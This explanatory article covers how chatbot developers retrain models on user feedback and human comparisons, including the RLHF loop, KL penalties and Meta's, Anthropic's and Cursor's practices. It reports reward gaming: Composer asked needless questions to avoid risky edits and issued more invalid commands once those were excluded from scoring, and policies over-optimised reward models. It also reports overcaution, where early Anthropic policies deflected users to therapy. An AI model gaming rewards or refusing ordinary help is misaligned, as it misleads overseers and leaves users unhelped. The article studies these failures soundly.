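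The method also depended heavily on filtering. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original reply. They also dropped pairs whose scores were very far apart, because this often happens when the request is vague. Training on user-guided rewrites improved the score on WildChat conversations by 23.4 points with the filters, but by only 2.5 without them. So a user's correction mostly helps when the reward model already scores the resulting rewrite higher, which limits how much users can teach the chatbot about things the reward model gets wrong.

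This result fits earlier research. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and short replies noisy, sparse and skewed towards crude judgements. Jin and colleagues list other kinds of bad data, including low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier request.

Variety among users improved the model. A dataset from 1,268 people, each contributing a few exchanges, produced a better model than one of equal size from ten people. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, but they didn't test this, because their experiment used a fixed set of conversations.

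### Separating a correction from a passing wish

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the person with the jumper replies that hot water shrinks wool, asks for numbered steps, and then asks what wine to serve with lamb. The point about hot water should change how the model answers everyone. The request for numbered steps may apply only to this person or this task, and the wine question is unrelated to the laundry advice. If developers treat the whole message as one correction, the model may start using numbered steps in every answer.

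Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present a method called SLIFT that splits a message into parts and treats them differently. Let V be the set of replies that fully satisfy the original request, and let V_c be the replies in V that also have some feature c that the user mentions. A language model sorts each feature as follows:

- *Fix*, if V_c = V. Every fully satisfactory reply has the feature, such as not ruining the jumper.
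- *Spec*, if V_c contains some of V but not all of it. Numbered steps are fine, but so is a paragraph.
- *Null*, if the comment gives no reliable direction for improving the reply. This covers separate requests, unclear remarks and instructions that conflict with the original task.

For a Fix, the developers compute the original model's word-by-word probabilities with the correction included in the input, then train a copy to match them without it. The correction becomes part of how the copy normally answers. An extra penalty keeps the copy's behavior otherwise close to the original's.

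Spec comments are used to train a separate add-on, which reads the request and the finished reply and either leaves the reply alone or suggests a change. If it suggests a change, the chat model revises the reply once. Null comments are not used for training. The original version of the chat model sorts the feedback, so it can label a user's confident mistake as a Fix if it fails to detect the error.

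With Qwen3-8B, one of the two models Li and colleagues tested, the sorting labeled 19.4% of the components in real users' feedback as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. If those labels are roughly right, fewer than one in five components supports changing the model's default behavior.

The researchers also had a language model check the first piece of feedback on each task. Feedback counted as fully usable if it was relevant to the reply, identified a problem, was specific and suggested what to do about it. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0% of tasks and real users on 50.4%. The gap stayed large, at 96.7% against 54.0%, after the researchers matched the types of task. Methods tested only on simulated users have therefore been tested with more usable feedback than real users tend to give.

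The gains from real feedback were correspondingly modest. The complete method raised the other model, Ministral3-14B, by about 3.8 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On new requests from real users, an automated judge found that the model's win rate against the logged replies rose by only about 1.1 points.

The separation itself helped. When Li and colleagues trained Fix and Spec feedback into the model's default behavior together, its IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. The score fell much further, to 57.6%, when they removed the examples that taught the add-on to leave a good reply alone.

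### Why useful feedback is scarce

Many conversations contain no feedback to sort. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained feedback. Jin and colleagues reported a much higher share, 26.5% of messages, probably because they counted almost any refinement of a request as feedback. Much of the feedback in the ChatGPT collection was also too vague to use, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

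To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. They identified four barriers, each involving a failing by the chatbot and a reaction by the user.

Ten of the 16 people had experienced the *common ground* barrier, where the chatbot loses track of the task. Many started a new chat or did the work themselves rather than explain everything again. The *verifiability* barrier comes from invented facts and sources. Checking them takes effort, so people skim the answer and don't complain about the errors they miss.

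The *communication* barrier is that users find it hard to put a fault into words. One person knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the model understood, and chatbots seldom asked clarifying questions that might have helped. The *informativeness* barrier concerns how much information each side gives. The chatbot leaves things out or changes things nobody mentioned, and the user responds with too little detail. One person admitted, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it".

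These habits both shrink and distort the training data. Someone who accepts a poor answer and fixes it by hand can leave the same log as someone who was delighted, because in both cases the conversation stops. Four of the five inexperienced users also indicated they hadn't known they could give feedback, so the corrections that reach developers probably come disproportionately from confident, persistent people. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they give reasons to doubt that silence means satisfaction.

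Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface meant to lower the barriers to giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people each did one writing task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the new interface. The researchers didn't train a model on that feedback, so we don't know whether it would make a better chatbot. But the result suggests that some of the noise in users' feedback comes from the design of the chat window, which developers can change more easily than users' behaviour.

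### Permission to train on chats

A company can train on its users' conversations only if it has kept them and has the right to use them. Which chats it may use depends on the law, its terms of service and the user's privacy settings. These differ between products and can change, so permission given for one service may not cover another.

Nie and colleagues describe the safeguards Meta applied after collecting the chats. Software filtered conversations for safety and checked for high-risk identifiers. This was meant to keep identifying information away from raters and out of training. Raters then read some of the remaining conversations to judge the replies. Users who think only computers are involved in training may not expect people to read their chats.

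Removing names also protects people less when the method learns about individuals. To write a persona, a developer has to link one person's conversations over time and summarize what that person tends to want. Jin and colleagues list privacy-preserving personalization as future work.

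## Retraining the model and starting the next round

The developer's method for training a new version on a batch of judgements determines how much the chatbot can change in one round, and whether it keeps changing in the same direction over several rounds.

### The loop as an algorithm

The developer starts with a policy that can already hold a conversation and, usually, a stock of older comparisons. Each round has six steps:

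1. Sample recent conversations, and cut each one off at a point where the chatbot is about to reply.
2. Have the current policy, or close variants of it, write at least two replies at that point, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train the reward model on both.
4. Train the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly, without straying too far from a reference model.
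5. Test the new policy, and release it if it passes.
6. Return to step 1, with conversations that people have had with the new policy.

To choose the sample in step 1 for Meta's chatbot, Nie and colleagues turn each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then remove some of the conversations whose numbers are nearly the same. They limit each character to 3% of the sample and reserve at least 10% for opening turns. Without the limit, conversations with a few popular characters could determine how the model plays all the others.

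In step 2, the replies have to differ enough for a choice between them to be informative. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's raters several snapshots of the assistant at once, from different rounds and different points in training. Meta also filters its pairs by how much the replies differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score replies by those alone.

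Step 3 keeps old comparisons in the mixture because new ones cover only the kinds of answers the latest policy gives. If that policy always recommends cold water for a wool jumper, raters get no chance to reject a hot wash. A reward model trained only on their choices would have no evidence against hot water, and the next policy could drift back to recommending it. Facebook's question-answering bot collapsed in 2016 for a similar reason, when its newest data was almost all praise. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

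Step 4 needs no further human judgements, so the model can practise on far more conversations. Bai and colleagues used a language model to generate 369,000 user messages, which they added to 137,000 from their earlier dataset. The generated messages worked about as well as the real ones.

### The objective and its penalty

In step 4, the developer looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

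J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β × E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

- x is the conversation so far, drawn from the sample in step 1.
- a is the reply that the policy π writes.
- r(x, a) is the reward model's score for that reply.
- E is the average over many conversations and, in the first term, many replies.
- KL is the divergence of π from the reference model, π_ref.
- β is the price of moving. It plays the same part as the λ that Bai and colleagues set to 0.001.

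This objective has an exact solution, which both Xiong and colleagues and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, use as their starting point:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible reply, so training only approximates the solution. But the formula still shows what the penalty does.

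Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a warm reply that scores 1.2 and a plain one that scores 0.4. With β at 1, the solution gives the warm reply a probability of 69%, which is also how often people would pick it under the Bradley-Terry rule. With β at 0.1, the probability rises to 99.97%. A small penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore turns a mild preference among raters into something the chatbot does nearly every time. A reply that the reference model never writes still has a probability of zero, whatever its score.

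The choice of reference matters even more once the loop repeats. Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply 0.8 points higher in every round, and β is 1. If every round uses the original model as its reference, the warm reply settles at 69%. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy, the gaps add up in the exponent, and the warm reply reaches 83% after two rounds, 92% after three and 98% after five. Xiong and colleagues note that when a method keeps moving the reference, the penalty limits each update, but the reward model's estimates come to dominate over many updates.

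Systems differ in which model they start from each round. Anthropic's researchers trained a new policy from the original model every round. Dong and colleagues continued from the last round's policy, which halved their training time, but still measured divergence from the original. Meta starts each version from Llama 3.1, then uses a reference that averages the starting model with later checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training). Starting afresh doesn't completely remove old habits, because each new version also trains on replies that recent versions wrote.

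Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the divergence.

### How Meta combines its training methods

Meta's developers use rejection sampling, SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning one after another in each cycle.

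The training examples come from rejection sampling. For each recent conversation, Nie and colleagues choose the most suitable model from a pool to write candidate replies, and keep the best one only if it clears a minimum score. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta develops alongside the chatbot but doesn't release because the 70-billion-parameter version is cheaper to run. The released model can therefore learn from the best replies of a much larger one. The developers rebuild this dataset from the latest traffic for every version.

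SFT then trains Llama 3.1 to imitate those replies. The training data also includes safety examples, demonstrations of skills such as image generation, corrections for known faults, and some of Llama 3.1's own training data to preserve its general abilities.

Meta next runs DPO on a small set of preference pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems. Other models may have written the replies in these pairs, so DPO can push the policy away from mistakes it no longer makes while missing newer ones. Nie and colleagues accept that limitation to get a quick fix.

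In the final stage, online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new replies to recent conversations and trains on the reward model's scores for them. The team first used an online form of DPO, which trains on preference pairs that record only which of two replies was better. It then switched to a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply's score with the average for replies to the same conversation. If four replies score 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6, the average is 0.8, so training makes the last reply more likely and the first two less likely, and leaves the third about where it was. In an A/B test, the switch from DPO raised engagement breadth by 1.52%. Breadth is the average share of measurement periods in which a user engages with the product at all.

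The developers also had to decide which conversations to practise on. Choosing those where the chatbot's replies got low average scores picked role-play and romantic conversations four times as often as it should have. Scores fell as conversations got longer, so they were a poor guide to difficulty. Nie and colleagues instead look for conversations where the scores of different replies vary widely, because under GRPO a conversation where every reply gets the same score gives the policy nothing to learn from.

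### Why old judgements are not enough

A reward model learns from the replies that raters saw, but training then produces a policy that writes different ones, so the reward model ends up scoring text that its raters hardly ever encountered. Dong and colleagues estimated from Anthropic's published training curves that the average ratio of a reply's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original was more than e^25, or about 72 billion. In a 200-word reply, a 13% increase in the probability of each word is enough to produce a ratio of about that size.

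Suppose a reward model has learned from comparisons between replies that recommend cold water for a stain on wool and replies that recommend a hot wash. The policy soon recommends cold water every time. Its replies now differ in other ways, such as whether they say to blot the stain or scrub it, and the old comparisons contain nothing about scrubbing. The reward model will still score these replies, but it may favour whichever sounds more like the earlier winners. With new comparisons, raters can mark down replies that recommend scrubbing because it damages wool.

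Bai and colleagues tested whether such data produces a better assistant. For their helpfulness data, raters made 44,000 comparisons while talking with the original assistant, 52,000 with a version that used rejection sampling, and 22,000 with reinforcement-learning policies that the researchers updated about once a week. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three sets to one trained without the third. But the preferred assistant's dataset was about 20% larger, and the researchers had also improved its training settings.

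So they ran a controlled experiment with two policies, both trained only for helpfulness and with identical settings, each using its own reward model. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons made with the original assistant, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each stage, for the same total. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which rules out dataset size and settings as the explanation.

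I read this as good evidence for collecting judgements on better replies, and weaker evidence for weekly retraining. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which left the underlying model unchanged, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the updated policies. Bai and colleagues also thought the raters' work had probably improved over the project, in which case the later comparisons were better judged as well as newer. In another test, raters preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers cautioned against assuming this would hold for real tasks.

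In an experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint on different conversations. One copy trained on conversations with the latest released model (which they call "near-policy prompts"), and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much people use the product among those who use it at all, and 1.6% higher on breadth.

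That is a large difference to come from the first half of a conversation. A chatbot tends to continue in the style of its earlier turns, so a policy trained on old conversations is trained to continue text it would no longer write. Newer conversations may also have characters and topics closer to what people wanted to talk about during the test. Whatever the cause, the result supports using recent conversations.

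### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons collected in late 2024. Each model had trained on every batch up to the date in its row. The table shows how often each model predicted the rater's choice in live chats. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
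|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

September's reward model did no better than chance on the October batch. After the developers added that batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 64.4%. For comparisons judged from transcripts, accuracy on the October batch rose from 57.2% before retraining to 72.1% after.

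Retraining neither harmed nor improved performance on older batches much. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. They credit their stable rating guidelines for the lack of conflict between batches, since a reward model can't fit both October's and December's ratings if the instructions were reversed in between.

The replies, characters and topics probably changed from month to month more than people's idea of an engaging reply did, and the reward model had probably learned cues specific to earlier batches. Part of the recovery after retraining could also come from learning the habits of the raters who worked on a batch. The results on batches later than the date in each row are therefore more relevant to the loop, because step 4 uses the reward model on replies from a policy that didn't exist when the raters made their choices.

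Noisy labels make some of these results look worse than they are. If 70% of the labels are right, a measured accuracy of 55% corresponds to a true accuracy of 62.5%. But a measured accuracy of 50% means the true accuracy is no better than chance, as long as more than half the labels are right.

Anthropic's final reward model was trained on data from all three stages, but its accuracy in predicting raters' choices still fell from 74% on the first stage to 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Unfamiliar replies therefore can't fully explain the decline. As the assistant improved, raters were increasingly choosing between two good replies, and those choices are harder to predict. Meta's last reward model shows no such decline from older batches to newer ones, so the failures of Meta's earlier reward models seem to come more from unfamiliar replies, a problem that retraining can fix.

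### What the theory promises

Xiong and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically to find when it should beat training once on a fixed dataset. They assumed that each reply has a true reward, that people choose between replies according to the Bradley-Terry rule, and that conversations always come from the same distribution. For simplicity, they also treated the reward as a weighted sum of d features of the reply.

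The main idea is that a comparison teaches the reward model only about features on which the two replies differ. In the simplest case, where past comparisons varied one feature at a time by one unit, the remaining uncertainty about a feature is

uncertainty = 1 / √(1 + n)

where n is the number of comparisons that varied it. Suppose 99 pairs of laundry replies differed in warmth and none differed in their advice about fabric. The uncertainty is 0.1 for warmth and 1 for fabric. One more comparison about warmth would barely reduce the first figure, while the first comparison about fabric would cut the second to 0.71. A fixed dataset leaves such gaps open for good. In the loop, the developer can go and collect the missing comparison.

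Xiong and colleagues therefore have two policies write the replies. One is the best policy the current data supports. The other, which they call the enhancer, differs from the first in the ways the reward model is most uncertain about, within a limit on the KL divergence between them. Developers can't calculate this uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so they use rougher ways to get variety. Anthropic used its mixture of snapshots, and Llama 2's developers varied how randomly the model chose words.

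If the developer explores enough and collects a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² in each round, the analysis guarantees with high probability that at least one policy will come within ε of the best achievable value of J within about d rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors). Halving the permitted error takes four times as many comparisons per round but no extra rounds. That policy may not be the last one, so the developer still has to work out which version is best.

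Dong and colleagues turned this into a practical recipe. They couldn't afford fresh human judgements, so they replaced the raters with a reward model trained on public preference data. In each of three rounds, a small Llama 3 model wrote several replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a preference pair. They then ran DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

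| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score | Chat-Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| DPO repeated with new replies | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1 |

All three tests use a language model as the judge. Repeating DPO with new replies improved the results on each, even though no person judged any of those replies. The sizes of the gains are less reliable, since the same final model scored 37.2% under a different configuration of the AlpacaEval judge.

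The substitution changes what the guarantee means, because each round still gives the policy new replies to learn from but gives the reward model no new information about people. If the reward model wrongly favours replies that recommend scrubbing wool, more rounds will bring the policy closer to recommending it. The recipe therefore depends on the reward model remaining a good judge of replies unlike those it trained on. That condition failed at Meta from one month to the next. Dong and colleagues suggest that the recipe works because judging replies generalises better than writing them, which may be true for a few rounds on familiar kinds of prompt. But their reward model's slight preference for longer replies (an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score) was probably one reason the trained policy wrote much longer replies than the model it started from.

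The theory also assumes that conversations come from a fixed distribution. This fails in any real conversation, because changing the policy changes the conversations that follow.

### Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

Anthropic and Meta both train on one reply at a time. They take a conversation up to a certain point, have the model write the next reply, and reward it based on that reply's score. This method is simple, but it doesn't account for what the reply leads to.

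Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get wine out of a jumper but doesn't say what the jumper is made of. Half of these jumpers are cotton, which a hot wash will clean, and half are wool, which it will ruin. The chatbot can recommend the hot wash immediately, or ask about the fabric and give the right instructions in its second turn. A clean jumper scores 1 and a ruined one scores 0, with 0.1 taken off if the person has to answer a question.

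| First reply | Score for that reply alone | Outcome if cotton | Outcome if wool | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a hot wash | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks what the jumper is made of | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The question scores badly on its own because it contains no advice. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability and β is 0.1, training on the score alone gives the hot wash a probability of 99.3%, while training on the average outcome gives the question 98.2%. The method and penalty are the same in both cases, but the model learns opposite habits depending on when the developer measures success.

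Rewarding outcomes doesn't always favour asking questions. If 95% of jumpers were cotton, guessing would earn an average reward of 0.95 and asking would still earn 0.9, so guessing would be the better policy.

A reward for the next reply can still reflect how that reply affects the rest of the conversation. A rater in a live chat may pick a question because they can see where it will lead. The reward misses this later effect when raters judge only the text in front of them, or when users approve a later reply instead, as Meta's users did when they saved their thumbs-up for the final instructions.

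To reward the whole conversation, a developer replaces the reply's own score with an estimate of everything that follows:

value of a reply = its own score + expected scores of later turns

The expectation covers both what the user might say next and how the chatbot would answer. There are several ways to estimate it, each with a drawback. Raters could compare finished conversations, for example, but that yields far fewer judgements. Anthropic got about four comparisons from each conversation, so comparing two finished conversations would produce one judgement instead of about eight.

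Logs of real conversations show what happened next, but only for the reply the chatbot actually sent. They also record only one outcome for the whole conversation, so if the user leaves happy after ten turns, the log doesn't show which turn was responsible.

The remaining option is to simulate the user. Scoring eight candidate replies by continuing the conversation from each one five times, for three more turns each time, takes 120 more chatbot replies and 120 simulated user messages. It also requires a simulated user who behaves like a real one. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues discuss this problem at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant. They find it much easier to simulate the computer that runs the assistant's commands than the person who supervises it.

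Nie and colleagues chose to train on single replies to avoid simulating full conversations, and they list better multi-turn methods as an open problem. They rely on frequent retraining to partly compensate. The next cycle's frozen conversations include the consequences of this cycle's replies, so the policy at least learns to respond to a user whose jumper has shrunk. But the bad score for that later turn never counts against the earlier reply that recommended the hot wash.

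Cursor had the opposite problem with its coding model, Composer, whose reward overvalued clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to people's code, and a reply with no edit couldn't lose points for bad code. If an edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 1, it is worth −0.2 on average, while a clarifying question is worth 0, even if the user has already explained everything. Training therefore made Composer ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop and changed the reward. Whether a reward undervalues or overvalues questions, it leaves out part of how a question burdens or helps the user.

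### How often developers retrain

| System | Time between versions | How a new version begins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | About a week, for about five weeks | New policy trained from the original model |
| Meta's social chatbot | About a month, with 15 versions in 15 months | New training run from Llama 3.1 |
| Cursor's Composer | As little as five hours | Adjustments to the version already in use |

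Cursor's schedule is by far the fastest of the three, with an improved Composer sometimes going out several times in a day. In its account, which the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' interactions with the current model. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and the developers update the model, run automated tests and release the new version if they find no serious regression.

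Jackson and colleagues want short cycles so that the model in training is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data. They say that even then, learning from live use is noisy and needs large batches. Older data would make learning harder and make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company with little traffic couldn't copy this schedule, because five hours of conversations wouldn't contain enough signal.

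In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and some gain on the first two measures is expected because they are close to what the training rewards.

Using live data so directly also exposes mistakes in how the developers process it. At first, Cursor's team threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore avoided a bad score whenever it issued an invalid command, and training made such commands more common on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

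Speed also limits testing. Meta tries each new version with real users for seven days, while Cursor's shortest cycles take about five hours. Cursor can run automated tests on a new version before release, but it can't wait a week to find out whether people are still happy with the code that version wrote.

The time people take to react sets another limit. Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since people would be judging finished work. A five-hour cycle could end before many of those judgements arrived.

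## Testing each version and detecting over-optimisation

A newly trained version usually scores higher with the reward model than the version before it. Beyond a certain amount of training, however, the replies get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called *over-optimisation*. Developers can't tell from the score when this begins, so they need other tests.

### Where more training starts to hurt

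Finding the turning point means measuring the true quality of replies at many stages of training, which takes more human judgements than most projects can collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised replies for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the true reward changed.

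They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, the selection step of rejection sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n replies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α is the benefit of moving away from the starting policy, and β is how quickly that benefit shrinks.

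This reinforcement learning example uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4. For comparison, the reward model's score rises by one point for each unit of d.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

The slope of the true reward is α − β − β ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Here that gives ln d = 1.5, so the true reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5. At a distance of 12.2, the policy is no better than when it started, although the score it is trained on has nearly tripled since the peak.

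For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence for the best of n replies is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to 1,000 replies and then found that it also held at 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data already collected.

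They give two main reasons why the score and the true reward diverge. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. A reply may score high because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, so choosing high-scoring replies selects for both. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings an average of only half a point of quality. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but can't reverse it.

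The second reason, which they think explains most of the decline, is that the policy starts writing replies unlike any the reward model trained on. Perhaps the more detailed replies about stained jumpers usually gave better advice, so the reward model learned to favour detail. The policy can then keep adding detail until its replies include material that doesn't help remove the stain, such as a long explanation of the structure of wool.

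Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but a larger policy made little difference. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods that leave out the reward model, such as DPO, can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

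### Anthropic's straight line

Bai and colleagues found a square-root relationship in Anthropic's training, which gives a roughly straight line when plotted against d. The line shows the reward model's score, so the true reward could still rise and fall.

Bai and colleagues explain the linear relationship between the score and the square root of the KL divergence by looking at small changes to a policy. Take a policy that is equally likely to write a warm reply and a plain one, where the warm reply scores 0.8 points higher. Raising the probability of the warm reply to 60% adds 0.08 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% adds 0.16, with a divergence of 0.082. The second change has twice the gain for about four times the divergence, which fits the square-root relationship. Bai and colleagues take this relationship as a sign that most of their training stayed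 in this range of small changes. It doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" checked for over-optimisation without collecting new judgements. It split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy using the first reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher than the second's. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. However, both halves came from the same group of raters, so this check can't detect a mistake that most of those raters make, such as preferring replies with dead links, because both reward models will learn it.

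A more direct test is to ask raters to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. Raters' preferences showed that the policy clearly improved during training, but not by the amount the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

A policy can also be over-optimised for one goal while under-optimised for another. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, but their helpfulness scores were ordinary. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to avoid harm, so the policies learned it quickly. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of requests for help.

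### Whether a new reward model cures it

Retraining the reward model each round, on judgements of the latest replies, should reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict if a developer did this k times and divided the distance equally between the rounds:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the constants from the table, one round that covers a distance of 8 gives a true reward of 1.35. Two rounds of 4 give 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total. The formula predicts that ten rounds could reach ten times the peak reward of one round. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down when there are too many small steps. A new reward model also doesn't remove the part of over-optimisation that comes from noise.

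Collecting more comparisons of the kind already used helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a simulated judge. The best true reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% as the data grows 500-fold. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely use grows with the logarithm itself, which roughly doubles over the same range.

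That theory assumes that the developer picks pairs of replies with no information about which are good. This assumption does not hold in the training loop, because each round's replies come from a policy that has learned from earlier judgements. Fresh comparisons may therefore be more useful than the formula suggests, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds directly, again with a reward model in place of human raters. This judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the reward models trained on the judge's choices had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. The judge compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They varied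 three parts of this process.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest; all of them; a fixed-size sample from every round | All of them worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest; the average of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy restarts | The original model after SFT; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The original model was most reliable |

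Keeping the comparisons from all rounds probably worked best because it gave the reward model more data. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest batch. Combining old reward models became more useful when Wolf and colleagues enlarged the models to 160 million parameters. Using the lowest or average of their scores then worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

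The choice of starting policy mattered most after a policy had over-optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made their replies too uniform, which left few alternatives for reinforcement learning to select. Blending improved the average from round to round, but the worst runs didn't recover. Restarting from the original model worked because it discarded the over-optimised policy and kept the better reward model.

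Retraining the reward model helps a lot, but even the best combination didn't eliminate over-optimisation, and most methods improved little after the third round. The result supports Anthropic's and Meta's practice of starting each version from an earlier model. Cursor instead keeps adjusting the version in use, which looks riskier, although its cycles may be too short for much over-optimisation to build up. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps every round with a very weak KL penalty, which gave their policies plenty of time to over-optimise.

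These experiments also leave out rater error, because their simulated judge is right by definition. Human raters can prefer a reply that only looks correct, and a reward model that predicts those raters perfectly will still reward the mistake. Retraining on more judgements of the same kind cannot fix this.

### Tests before release

Before trying a new version on the public, Nie and colleagues at Meta test it on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also measure faults such as false refusals, failures to follow character instructions and unformatted blocks of text. The version must also pass automated safety tests and a review by people who try to provoke unsafe replies.

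Another test is the win rate, which is how often a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's in conversations not used for training. The developers calculate it with both the pointwise reward model, which they also use for reinforcement learning, and the pairwise one. A version that has learned to exploit the pointwise model might not do as well with the pairwise model.

Before the public launch, raters also compared each version with its predecessor in live chats that continued from a randomly chosen reply. For versions 2 to 7, raters preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the pointwise reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

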